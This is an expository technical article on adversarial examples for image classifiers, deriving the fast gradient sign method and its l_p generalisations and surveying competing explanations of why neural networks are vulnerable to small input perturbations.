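# Adversarial Training with l_p-Bounded Perturbations: The Fast Gradient Sign Method and Its Extensions

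## Adversarial examples and the worst-case training objective

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model to inputs that have been altered, within a small limit, to make the model perform as badly as possible. It grew out of image recognition, where researchers reported in 2013 that a change too small for a person to see could make an accurate neural network name the wrong object. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. The change, written δ, is called the perturbation. The method requires a rule for which changes count as small and a procedure for finding the worst of them. Most of its history concerns the procedure, because an exact search is usually infeasible and the substitutes that require less computation sometimes fail.

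### Classifiers, losses and input gradients

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and uses its weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts, to compute a score for each class. A loss L(θ, x, y) measures the classifier's error on x when the correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

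In a toy example, an image has two pixels, x = (0.5, 0.4), on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a network has two hidden units. The first computes 3x₁ − x₂ and the second x₁ + 2x₂. Both are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's score is z = 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.3, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two units, and a positive score means class A, the correct class here. For this image, h₁ = 1.1 and h₂ = 1.3, so z = 0.6. The logistic function converts this score to a probability of 0.646 for class A, and the loss is 0.437.

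Backpropagation goes through the same computation in reverse and multiplies the slopes of the steps:

- The slope of the loss with respect to z is 0.646 − 1 = −0.354.
- Since z contains 2h₁ and −h₂, the slopes for the hidden units are −0.709 and +0.354.
- Pixel 1 enters the hidden units with weights 3 and 1, so its slope is 3 × (−0.709) + 1 × 0.354 = −1.77.
- Pixel 2 enters with weights −1 and 2, so its slope is +1.42.

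The pair g = (−1.77, +1.42) is the input gradient, so darkening the first pixel or brightening the second raises the loss. Ordinary training uses the backward pass to compute gradients for the weights, and extending that pass to the pixels adds little computation.

### Norms and the changes they allow

A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The general l_p norm is

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p), for p ≥ 1.

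The l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the l_2 norm is ordinary length. As p grows, the largest absolute change dominates, and the limit, called the l_∞ norm or max norm, is the largest absolute change to any pixel. The perturbation (−0.1, +0.1) has an l_1 norm of 0.2, an l_2 norm of 0.141 and an l_∞ norm of 0.1. The perturbations whose norm is at most a budget ε form a norm ball.

On a plot with one pixel on each axis, the three balls of radius 0.1 have different shapes, and whether the toy image has an adversarial example depends on which ball is used. Both hidden units stay active throughout all three balls, so the score is exactly 5x₁ − 4x₂ − 0.3 and the worst point of each ball can be worked out by hand.

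| Norm limited to 0.1 | Shape of the ball | Worst allowed change | Score afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | Diamond with its corners on the axes | (−0.1, 0) | 0.1 | Still correct |
| l_2 | Disc | (−0.078, +0.062) | about −0.04 | Wrong |
| l_∞ | Square | (−0.1, +0.1) | −0.3 | Wrong |

At equal radius, the l_1 diamond lies inside the l_2 disc, which lies inside the l_∞ square. The gap widens with the number of pixels, so a perturbation budget can be interpreted only if its norm is known. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, set the budgets for this dataset at 8/255 in l_∞ and 0.5 in l_2. A perturbation that moves every value by the full 8/255 has an l_2 length of 1.74, more than three times the l_2 budget.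 But the l_2 budget lets a single value move by half its range, which the l_∞ budget forbids.

### From average loss to worst-case loss

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss over n training examples small:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ).

Adversarial training puts a maximum inside the average:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max{ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) : ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε }.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) centred *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* on this min-max form, whose history in robust optimisation they traced to Abraham Wald. They called the attacker's search for a perturbation the inner maximisation and the defender's search for weights the outer minimisation. Each example gets its own perturbation, and the worst perturbation for an example can change when the weights change.

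The formula is attractive because, if the largest loss in the ball is low enough, no point in the ball can fool the network, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one. A low average loss over random changes doesn't guarantee this. In the toy case, uniform noise drawn from the l_∞ square leaves the mean score at 0.6 and flips the decision in only about 6% of draws, although the corner of the square always flips it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) made the same point about rare failures in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*: a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion trials.

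### Why the inner maximisation is hard

The toy problem is easy because the network is linear throughout the ball. A larger network is not linear throughout the ball, since its n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units, and the score can have a different slope under each pattern. A search that increases the loss from one starting point may therefore stop at a local maximum and miss a higher one elsewhere in the ball.

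Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given l_p distance is NP-complete. A proposed example can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case. The proof uses the fact that ReLU networks can compute Boolean formulas, so a perfect attack would also solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. Proving that no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete. Finding weights that make a network robust on even one input is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, because it requires deciding whether some choice of weights withstands all perturbations. Theorists believe that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder still.

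These theorems describe the worst case, using networks built for the proof, and the problem may be easier on trained networks. Marro and Lombardi also ran a pool of seven approximate attacks on small networks for which they could compute the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. The pool overestimated that distance by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average. This is encouraging, but the same comparison can't be made for the large networks that people most want to protect, because their exact distances are too hard to compute.

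### The discovery of 2013

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the phenomenon in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used small fully connected networks and a classifier built on an autoencoder. For the photographs of ImageNet, they used AlexNet, a convolutional network. They also used a network of about a billion weights, trained without labels on about ten million images from YouTube.

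Their attack began from a slightly different problem from the min-max objective. They fixed a wrong label and looked for the nearest image, in l_2 distance, that the network would give that label, with every pixel kept between 0 and 1. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates the method, the exact problem was too difficult, so they minimised a sum instead:

c · ‖x′ − x‖₂² + loss(x′, wrong label), with every pixel of x′ in [0, 1].

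The first term keeps the altered image x′ close to the original, and the second pushes it towards the wrong label. The constant c sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. If c is too large, the label may never change, and if it is too small, the image changes more than necessary. A line search over c finds the value that gives the nearest adversarial example. For each c, the minimisation uses box-constrained L-BFGS, an iterative optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients and keeps pixel values within their allowed range.

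According to the summary in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), this search reliably found adversarial examples. On ImageNet, some were indistinguishable from the originals to the human eye. The same altered image often fooled other networks too, including networks with a different architecture or trained on a different subset of the data, so the cause could not be specific to one set of weights. Shallow softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, was also vulnerable.

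Szegedy and colleagues then trained on a mixture of natural and adversarial examples, the first adversarial training of the kind described here. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the mixture regularised the network somewhat, reducing overfitting to the training set. Nobody at the time showed that it improved on dropout, the standard regulariser that switches off random units during training, on a leading benchmark. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this partly to the amount of computation required. For example, if the line search tries ten values of c and each run takes twenty steps, one adversarial example requires two hundred gradient computations, while ordinary training needs one for the same image. With that much computation, few people could run the experiment widely. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along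 the sign of the input gradient.

Adversarial training, like ordinary data augmentation, adds altered images to the training set. Ordinary augmentation uses shifted or mirrored copies of the training images. Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished the two methods by how likely the altered images are to occur in later use. A shifted digit may well appear in the test set, but an adversarial digit is very unlikely to occur naturally and is used in training to expose a flaw in the model's decision rule. Shifted copies can also be reused throughout training, whereas adversarial examples depend on the current weights and become outdated as the weights change.

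### What a norm ball leaves out

Goodfellow and colleagues justified the max norm by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes below that size. The argument holds for changes that small, but the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255. Croce and colleagues rely on a weaker premise, that the true label should stay the same for every perturbation within the budget.

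There is also some evidence for preferring the max norm to the others. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, found a 7 and a 9 in MNIST that are 19.9 apart in l_1. Changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.1 leaves a digit legible but gives an l_1 distance of 78.4. An l_1 ball large enough to include that harmless change would therefore also include the change from the 7 to the 9. In the max norm, the same 7 and 9 are 0.996 apart, nearly the full range of pixel values.

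Every l_p norm is a poor model of human sight. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that closeness in an l_p norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. For example, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation is almost invisible but very large in any l_p norm, because it changes nearly every pixel. Convention seems to explain much of the use of these norms. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found pixel norms in 27, half of which used them because earlier papers had.

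Real attackers are not always limited to small perturbations. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, described someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and must evade an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the attacker to succeed and will tolerate cropping or an added border, so the change can be large. Training inside an l_p ball may not help against such changes. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that models hardened against l_∞ perturbations remain vulnerable to small rotations and translations.

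Carlini and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, accepted that the l_p setting is "highly limited" but defended it because it is precise enough for a claim to be proved wrong, and because a model that fails inside a small ball will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer constraints. It seems right to treat robustness in a norm ball as a minimum requirement that does not by itself make a system secure.

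### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Ideal robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball. It can never exceed clean accuracy, because δ = 0 is always in the ball. It is also as hard to compute as the inner maximisation, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

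Such a count is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can fail on an input that is still vulnerable. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues leave them out of their ranking because the bound often underestimates robustness by a wide margin. A published robust accuracy therefore has to come with the norm, the perturbation budget and the attack used to measure it. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for their CIFAR-10 network against an iterated attack with full access to its gradients, and more than 64% for the same network against weaker attacks without that access.

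An attack can also fail on a model that is not robust. Some defences cause gradient masking, in which damaging perturbations still exist but the input gradient no longer points to them. Carlini and colleagues observed that other researchers soon broke most proposed defences, and they asked that every evaluation include adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence.

For routine comparison the field settled on AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in turn, each only on the inputs that have survived so far:

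1. a gradient attack with automatic step sizes on the cross-entropy loss;
2. the same attack on a loss based on the margin between class scores;
3. a search for the smallest successful perturbation;
4. a random search that uses no gradients.

An early leader of the CIFAR-10 ranking had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its developers had added one more attack in their own evaluation, which lowered the robust accuracy to 66.56%. This small drop suggests that AutoAttack's estimate was already close to the model's true robust accuracy, though a stronger attack could still lower the estimate.

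## 2014: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) grew out of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why adversarial examples exist. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and that in a nearly linear model a single gradient is enough to find the direction of attack. Earlier speculation had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues had compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which are vanishingly rare among the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. If so, an attacker has to search for tiny pockets of error, as L-BFGS does.

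### The linear explanation

A linear model with n inputs computes an activation wᵀx = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and a perturbation δ adds wᵀδ to it. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, wᵀδ is largest when each entry is +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. In symbols, δ = ε · sign(w). Every input then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the activation rises by

wᵀδ = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn,

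where m is the average absolute weight. The max norm of this perturbation is ε however many inputs there are, but its effect grows with their number.

For a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072), with m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the activation changes by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. Each value contributes only 0.0003, but together they would lower a correct score of 0.6 to −0.36 and flip the decision.

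Random noise of the same size changes the output far less. If each value moves by +ε or −ε with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖w‖₂, or εm√n when all weights have equal magnitude. In the example the standard deviation is 0.017, smaller than 0.96 by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. (With unequal weights the factor is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is never more than √n.) A classifier can therefore be stable under visible noise and still fail under a much fainter, deliberately chosen change. Goodfellow and colleagues used the term "accidental steganography" for the way a linear model responds to whatever signal lines up with its weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

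Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers have made them behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, and a maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several linear functions, is piecewise linear. Designers usually tune even sigmoid networks carefully to keep the units near the middle of their S-shaped curve, where it is nearly straight. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this near-linearity, which makes networks easy to optimise, may also make them easy to perturb.

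### Deriving the one-step attack

If the loss is nearly linear around x, its first-order Taylor expansion should be a good guide to nearby points:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + gᵀδ,

where g is the input gradient at x. The first term on the right doesn't depend on δ, so the inner maximisation reduces to

maximise g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

The max norm limits each entry separately, so the entries don't compete for a shared budget and each can take its own best value. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. If gᵢ is zero, the choice makes no difference, and the sign function returns zero. Together these choices give the fast gradient sign method:

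δ = ε · sign(g).

The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as a pixel with a large one, because even a small gradient adds to the loss and moving one pixel does not limit how far the others can move. This is specific to the max norm, and other norms lead to other closed forms.

For the two-pixel network of the previous section, g was (−1.77, +1.42). With ε = 0.1, FGSM darkens the first pixel by 0.1 and brightens the second by 0.1. This moves the input to the worst corner of the square. The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.1 × (1.77 + 1.42) = 0.32, from 0.44 to 0.76. The true loss there is 0.85. The approximation underestimates the loss, but the attack uses it only to choose a perturbation, and it gives the right one.

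The attack needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute g. A second forward pass shows whether the network misclassifies the altered image. FGSM uses one gradient computation per image, while the L-BFGS search in the earlier example used two hundred for one image.

### Logistic regression, where the step is exact

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation. The model has labels y of −1 or +1 and assigns the label +1 a probability of σ(wᵀx + b), where σ is the logistic function and b is a constant offset. The loss is ζ(−y(wᵀx + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) is the softplus function. It depends on x only through the margin y(wᵀx + b), which is positive when the classification is correct, and it rises as the margin falls. The perturbation in the ball that lowers the margin most therefore raises the loss most.

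The derivation takes three steps:

1. The input gradient is a positive number times −yw, so FGSM gives δ = −εy · sign(w).
2. This changes the margin by y · wᵀδ = −εy²‖w‖₁, which equals −ε‖w‖₁ because y² = 1.
3. The worst-case loss is therefore ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(wᵀx + b)).

Goodfellow and colleagues print a slightly different formula, ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − wᵀx − b)), which agrees with the correct one only when y = +1. They took the sign of the gradient to be −sign(w), but for the negative class it is +sign(w). For an example with y = −1, wᵀx + b = −2 and ε‖w‖₁ = 1, the ordinary loss is 0.127 and the true worst-case loss is 0.313. The printed formula gives 0.049, which wrongly implies that the attack lowers the loss.

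The correct formula also gives an exact test of robustness, since an input withstands every allowed perturbation if its margin is greater than ε‖w‖₁. Few margins are that large in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test digits, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error to 99%.

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles an l_1 weight penalty, a common regulariser that adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep weights small. The penalty is outside ζ, so it pulls each weight toward zero with constant strength λ, however well the model is doing. The adversarial term is inside ζ, so its pull has strength ε · σ(ε‖w‖₁ − margin), which fades as the margin grows. With ε‖w‖₁ = 1, an example with a margin of 2 exerts 27% of the full pull, and one with a margin of 6 exerts less than 1%. An example that is safe from the attack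 by a wide margin therefore has almost no further influence. When the model is too weak to reach such margins, the pull persists and makes the underfitting worse.

A weight penalty is even more pessimistic for classifiers with many classes, because it treats each class score as though an attacker could perturb it independently, when a single perturbation must affect all the scores at once. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied the penalty to the first layer of a maxout network on MNIST, a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training data. Adversarial training worked well on such networks with ε = 0.25, a value a hundred times larger.

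### What the attack did to trained networks

| Model | Data | ε | Error on FGSM examples | Mean confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The MNIST budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range and plainly visible, but people still read the digits easily because the images are essentially black and white. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to data preprocessed to have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it can't be compared directly with the later standard of 8/255. On ImageNet, where the images are much larger, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the classification that GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, gave a photograph with ε = 0.007,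 which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

The radial basis function (RBF) network in the last row of the table tests the linear explanation. It is strongly nonlinear because it gives a high score only near particular points in the input space. FGSM still caused many errors, but the network's confidence in them was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. However, RBF units generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper networks with quadratic units, but every version that resisted the attack had a high error on its training set.

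A linear function grows more extreme with distance from the data, so a nearly linear model should be confident about meaningless inputs. A maxout network assigned more than 50% probability to a digit class for 98.35% of Gaussian noise images, while an RBF network never did. The maxout network's mean confidence in these errors was 92.8%.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tracked the network's class scores along the FGSM direction as ε varied. The scores were visibly piecewise linear, and once a wrong class had the highest score, it kept it over a wide range of ε. This suggests that adversarial examples occupy broad regions rather than tiny pockets, which helps explain why one example often fools several models. A perturbation only needs to point roughly along the gradient, and different models trained for the same task may have similar gradients. If those models all resemble the linear classifier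 fitted to the same data, they should also make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a softmax regression both misclassified an example made for the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The maxout and RBF networks agreed in only 54.3% of such cases.

Two other defences performed badly. The first was a model that learns the distribution of the images as well as their labels, which might let it detect that adversarial images are unnatural. It had an error rate of 97.5% at ε = 0.25. The second was to average the predictions of several networks, which would help if adversarial examples exploited the quirks of individual networks. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted a single member.

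### Training on FGSM examples

Because the attack is so fast, it can run inside the training loop. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss on the altered input:

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(g), y).

They set α = 0.5 as a first guess, found that it worked and did not tune it. With α = 0 the formula would become a one-step approximation to the min-max objective. With α = 0.5, half of the weight stays on ordinary data. For each batch of examples, training then goes as follows:

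1. Run a forward and a backward pass on the original inputs. The backward pass gives both the gradient for the weights and the input gradient g.
2. Compute x′ = x + ε · sign(g) and keep the original label y.
3. Run a forward and a backward pass on x′, treating x′ as a fixed input.
4. Average the two weight gradients, update θ and discard x′.

This takes two forward and two backward passes where ordinary training takes one of each, so it roughly doubles the computation.

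Theory gave reason to expect adversarial training to help deep networks. A linear model can't keep its output constant around each training point while also giving different outputs at different training points. A network with a hidden layer and enough units can approximate a function that does both. The adversarial term makes training favour such a function, which ordinary training doesn't do.

On MNIST, training with ε = 0.25 reduced the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The remaining mistakes had a mean confidence of 81.4%, so a user could not have spotted them by looking for low-confidence predictions. Training this way also slightly reduced the error on ordinary digits, which started a separate line of work on adversarial training as a regulariser.

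Training on random noise did little to protect networks against FGSM examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained control networks on images with added random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial perturbations. The error on FGSM examples was 86.2% when the noise moved every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, and 90.4% when it moved each pixel by a random amount between −ε and +ε, compared with 89.4% with no special training. The linear explanation accounts for this, since random noise has an expected effect of zero along any fixed direction and in many cases makes the example easier to classify. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as a way of selecting the noisy versions of an image that are hardest for the model to classify.

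The 17.9% error was measured with the same one-step attack that the network had trained on, and researchers later found that multi-step attacks defeat such networks. One of the original results looks like an early sign of this weakness. FGSM examples made with the gradients of the network without adversarial training gave the adversarially trained network an error of 19.6%. Examples made with the trained network's own gradients ought to cause at least as much error, but they caused only 17.9%. The gap is under two percentage points and may mean little, though it is what one would expect if the gradients had become a less reliable guide to which perturbations cause errors.

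### Why the weights cannot anticipate the attack

Step 3 of the procedure treats x′ as fixed, although x′ depends on the weights through g. A full derivative of the adversarial loss would include both the effect of the weights on the loss at x′ and their effect on the choice of x′. The second effect involves the derivative of the sign function, which is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. A small change in the weights usually leaves every sign unchanged, but when a sign does flip, the perturbation jumps by 2ε in that pixel, and the derivative does not capture the jump. Gradient descent therefore adjusts the weights to the current perturbation without accounting for how the next one will differ.

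For logistic regression, holding δ = −εy · sign(w) fixed gives the same weight gradient as differentiating the exact worst-case loss, as long as no weight is zero. In a deep network, FGSM may miss the worst perturbation, and ignoring how the perturbation changes with the weights can matter. Goodfellow and colleagues tried two attacks with useful derivatives: adding a scaled copy of the gradient and rotating the input slightly towards the gradient. Neither regularised the network nearly as well as FGSM, and the researchers suggested that these adversarial examples were less difficult.

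### Dimension and the size of the weights

The product εmn suggests that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of pixels. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that the clean activation wᵀx grows too. If weights and pixels keep the same distributions as n increases, the ratio of the perturbation's effect to the activation stays constant.

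They tested this on MNIST threes and sevens with linear support vector machines (SVMs), which find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. One SVM used the original 28 × 28 images and the other used enlarged 200 × 200 versions, with 51 times as many pixels. Both had an error of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took perturbations with an l_2 length of 4.6 for the original images and 31 for the enlarged ones. Both lengths correspond to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra dimensions had not made the attack easier.

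*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected the original argument in another way. Networks are normally initialized with weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs d, which keeps activations about the same size in wide and narrow layers. The typical weight then shrinks as 1/√d, and the effect of the perturbation grows as √d. In the CIFAR-10 example, an image with four times as many pixels would raise the shift from 0.96 to about 1.9, whereas the uncorrected formula gives 3.9. The clean activation stays roughly constant, so the perturbation's effect still grows relative to it.

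They proved this scaling for a broad class of ReLU networks at initialization, regardless of how the layers are arranged. They then tested it on trained convolutional networks by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256, copying pixels to fill the larger images. Accuracy didn't depend on image size, but the l_1 norm of the input gradient grew as √d, and vulnerability increased with it. Strong adversarial training weakened and eventually removed this dependence on image size.

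The two experiments are compatible. When an enlarged image contains k copies of each pixel, a classifier can give each copy 1/k of the original weight. This leaves the scores and ‖w‖₁ unchanged, so the attack is no more effective than before. SVM training penalizes large weights and so tends towards this solution. The convolutional networks evidently did not learn it without adversarial training. High dimension therefore makes vulnerability likely under ordinary training, but not inevitable.

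### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. To change its decision, an attacker has to turn the right half from black past mid-grey, and a person would then also say that the image had changed class. Linear behaviour in 10,000 dimensions is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, and something must also cause the weights to tilt towards directions that people consider irrelevant.

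They proposed that the decision boundary is tilted. Real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a classifier can rely on the second kind with almost no loss of accuracy. In a two-dimensional example, x₁ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while x₂ is noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. A classifier that uses only x₁ has its boundary at a distance of 1 from each class. If the boundary tilts by 81 degrees, the distance falls to cos 81°, or 0.16. At 89 degrees it is 0.017. Even then, the noise in x₂ is far too small to push an ordinary example across the boundary, so test accuracy does not reveal the tilt, but an attacker who can change x₂ needs only a small perturbation.

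Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt on the threes and sevens as the angle between the SVM's weights and the difference between the average three and the average seven. As they weakened the regularisation, the angle rose from about 5% to 92% of a right angle. The perturbations needed to fool the classifier became smaller and looked like noise, as they do for deep networks. At the weakest settings, test error also rose, a sign of overfitting. They conjectured that a nonlinear version of the same overfitting causes the adversarial examples of deep networks, but they did not test this.

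Much of this account is compatible with the linear one. Tanay and Griffin's tilted classifiers are still linear, so a single gradient step finds their adversarial examples. The tilt also explains why the weights point in a direction that leaves the classifier vulnerable to small perturbations, which Goodfellow and colleagues had left open. The conjecture about overfitting is weaker because it has to explain why networks that overfitted to different training sets would misclassify the same altered images, often in the same way, a problem Goodfellow and colleagues had already raised.

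Experiments also provide evidence that the fragile directions carry real information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes training images that were perturbed towards a wrong class and then relabelled as that class. To a person, nearly every new label is wrong. A classifier trained only on such CIFAR-10 images nonetheless reached 63.3% accuracy on the ordinary test set when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when the original class determined the wrong class. Guessing would give about 10%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify the classes in natural images. The paper calls these patterns non-robust features and concludes that vulnerability does not come from one particular type of model. If so, making models less linear would not remove the cause, because using these features would still improve accuracy on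 the training data.

### How linear the networks are

A more direct objection is that real networks are not linear between an image and its adversarial version. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a way to find every point along a line where a ReLU network switches from one linear piece to another. They found that lines in the FGSM direction crossed many pieces. For ordinarily trained networks on one of their two image datasets, the median line in that direction had 1.36 times as many pieces per unit length as a line in a random direction.

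A function with many small bends can still be nearly linear if its slope stays about the same, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way. The average difference was more than 250%, and they concluded that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. The result shows that a linear approximation poorly predicts the size of the change, but it is weaker evidence about the gradient's direction. A gradient that grows to 3.5 times its original length without turning also differs by 250%, and FGSM would choose the same perturbation from either gradient.

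The approximation is more accurate at smaller budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of adversarial training and gradient penalty, then attacked them with an iterated method at 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's input gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless of the training method. That budget is about a sixth of 8/255, so the result does not rule out the approximation failing at the budgets that became standard.

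Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved a result about networks with one hidden layer and random weights. For an input of length √d, the typical output and the typical length of its gradient don't depend on d, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. A step of roughly constant length along the gradient is therefore enough, with high probability, to reverse the sign of the output. With d = 3,072, the input has a length of about 55, so the step is small relative to the input, and it becomes relatively smaller as d grows. Bubeck and colleagues presented the theorem as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. However, it applies to untrained networks and to a step along g itself rather than along its sign.

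No explanation of adversarial examples has won general acceptance. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, wrote that there was still no consensus on the basic mechanism and proposed superposition as a major cause. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead points to the high dimension of what it calls machine perceptual manifolds, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open research question. The most plausible role for the linear explanation is the one given in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), where near-linearity lets an attack succeed by following the gradient,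 while the arrangement of features inside the network determines which directions are sensitive.

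## 2015: from the max norm to any l_p norm

FGSM maximizes a linear approximation of the loss under a limit on the perturbation's max norm. In *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) solved the same problem for every l_p norm. Their one-step attacks, called l_p-FGSM, include FGSM as the case p = ∞. They also showed that training on these perturbations is approximately the same as penalizing the size of the input gradient.

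Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, arrived at nearly the same method. They started from robust optimisation, which looks for solutions that remain good under the worst allowed error in the data. They wrote training as a min-max problem, linearised the inner maximisation and gave the steps for p = 1, 2 and ∞, but no formula for general p. Their procedure updates the weights using only perturbed inputs, which corresponds to α = 0 in the mixed loss of Goodfellow and colleagues.

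### Deriving the general step

The linearised problem is

maximise gᵀδ = g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

Under the max norm, each entry of δ has its own limit. When p is finite, one limit applies to all of them together, so a larger change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. Lyu and colleagues solved for δ under this constraint using Lagrange multipliers. Hölder's inequality gives the same answer and also proves that no allowed perturbation does better.

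The inequality uses the dual exponent q, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. If p = 2, then q = 2, and if p = 4, then q = 4/3. The extreme values pair up, so p = ∞ goes with q = 1, and p = 1 with q = ∞. For any g and δ,

gᵀδ ≤ ‖g‖_q · ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε‖g‖_q.

The linearised loss therefore cannot rise by more than ε‖g‖_q. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, a short proof of the inequality also reveals which perturbation attains the bound:

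1. Young's inequality states that ab ≤ aᵖ/p + b^q/q for non-negative a and b, with equality only when aᵖ = b^q.
2. Put a = |δᵢ|/‖δ‖_p and b = |gᵢ|/‖g‖_q, and add the inequalities for all i. The p-th powers of the first fraction sum to 1, as do the q-th powers of the second, so the right-hand side is 1/p + 1/q = 1. Multiplying by both norms gives Hölder's inequality.
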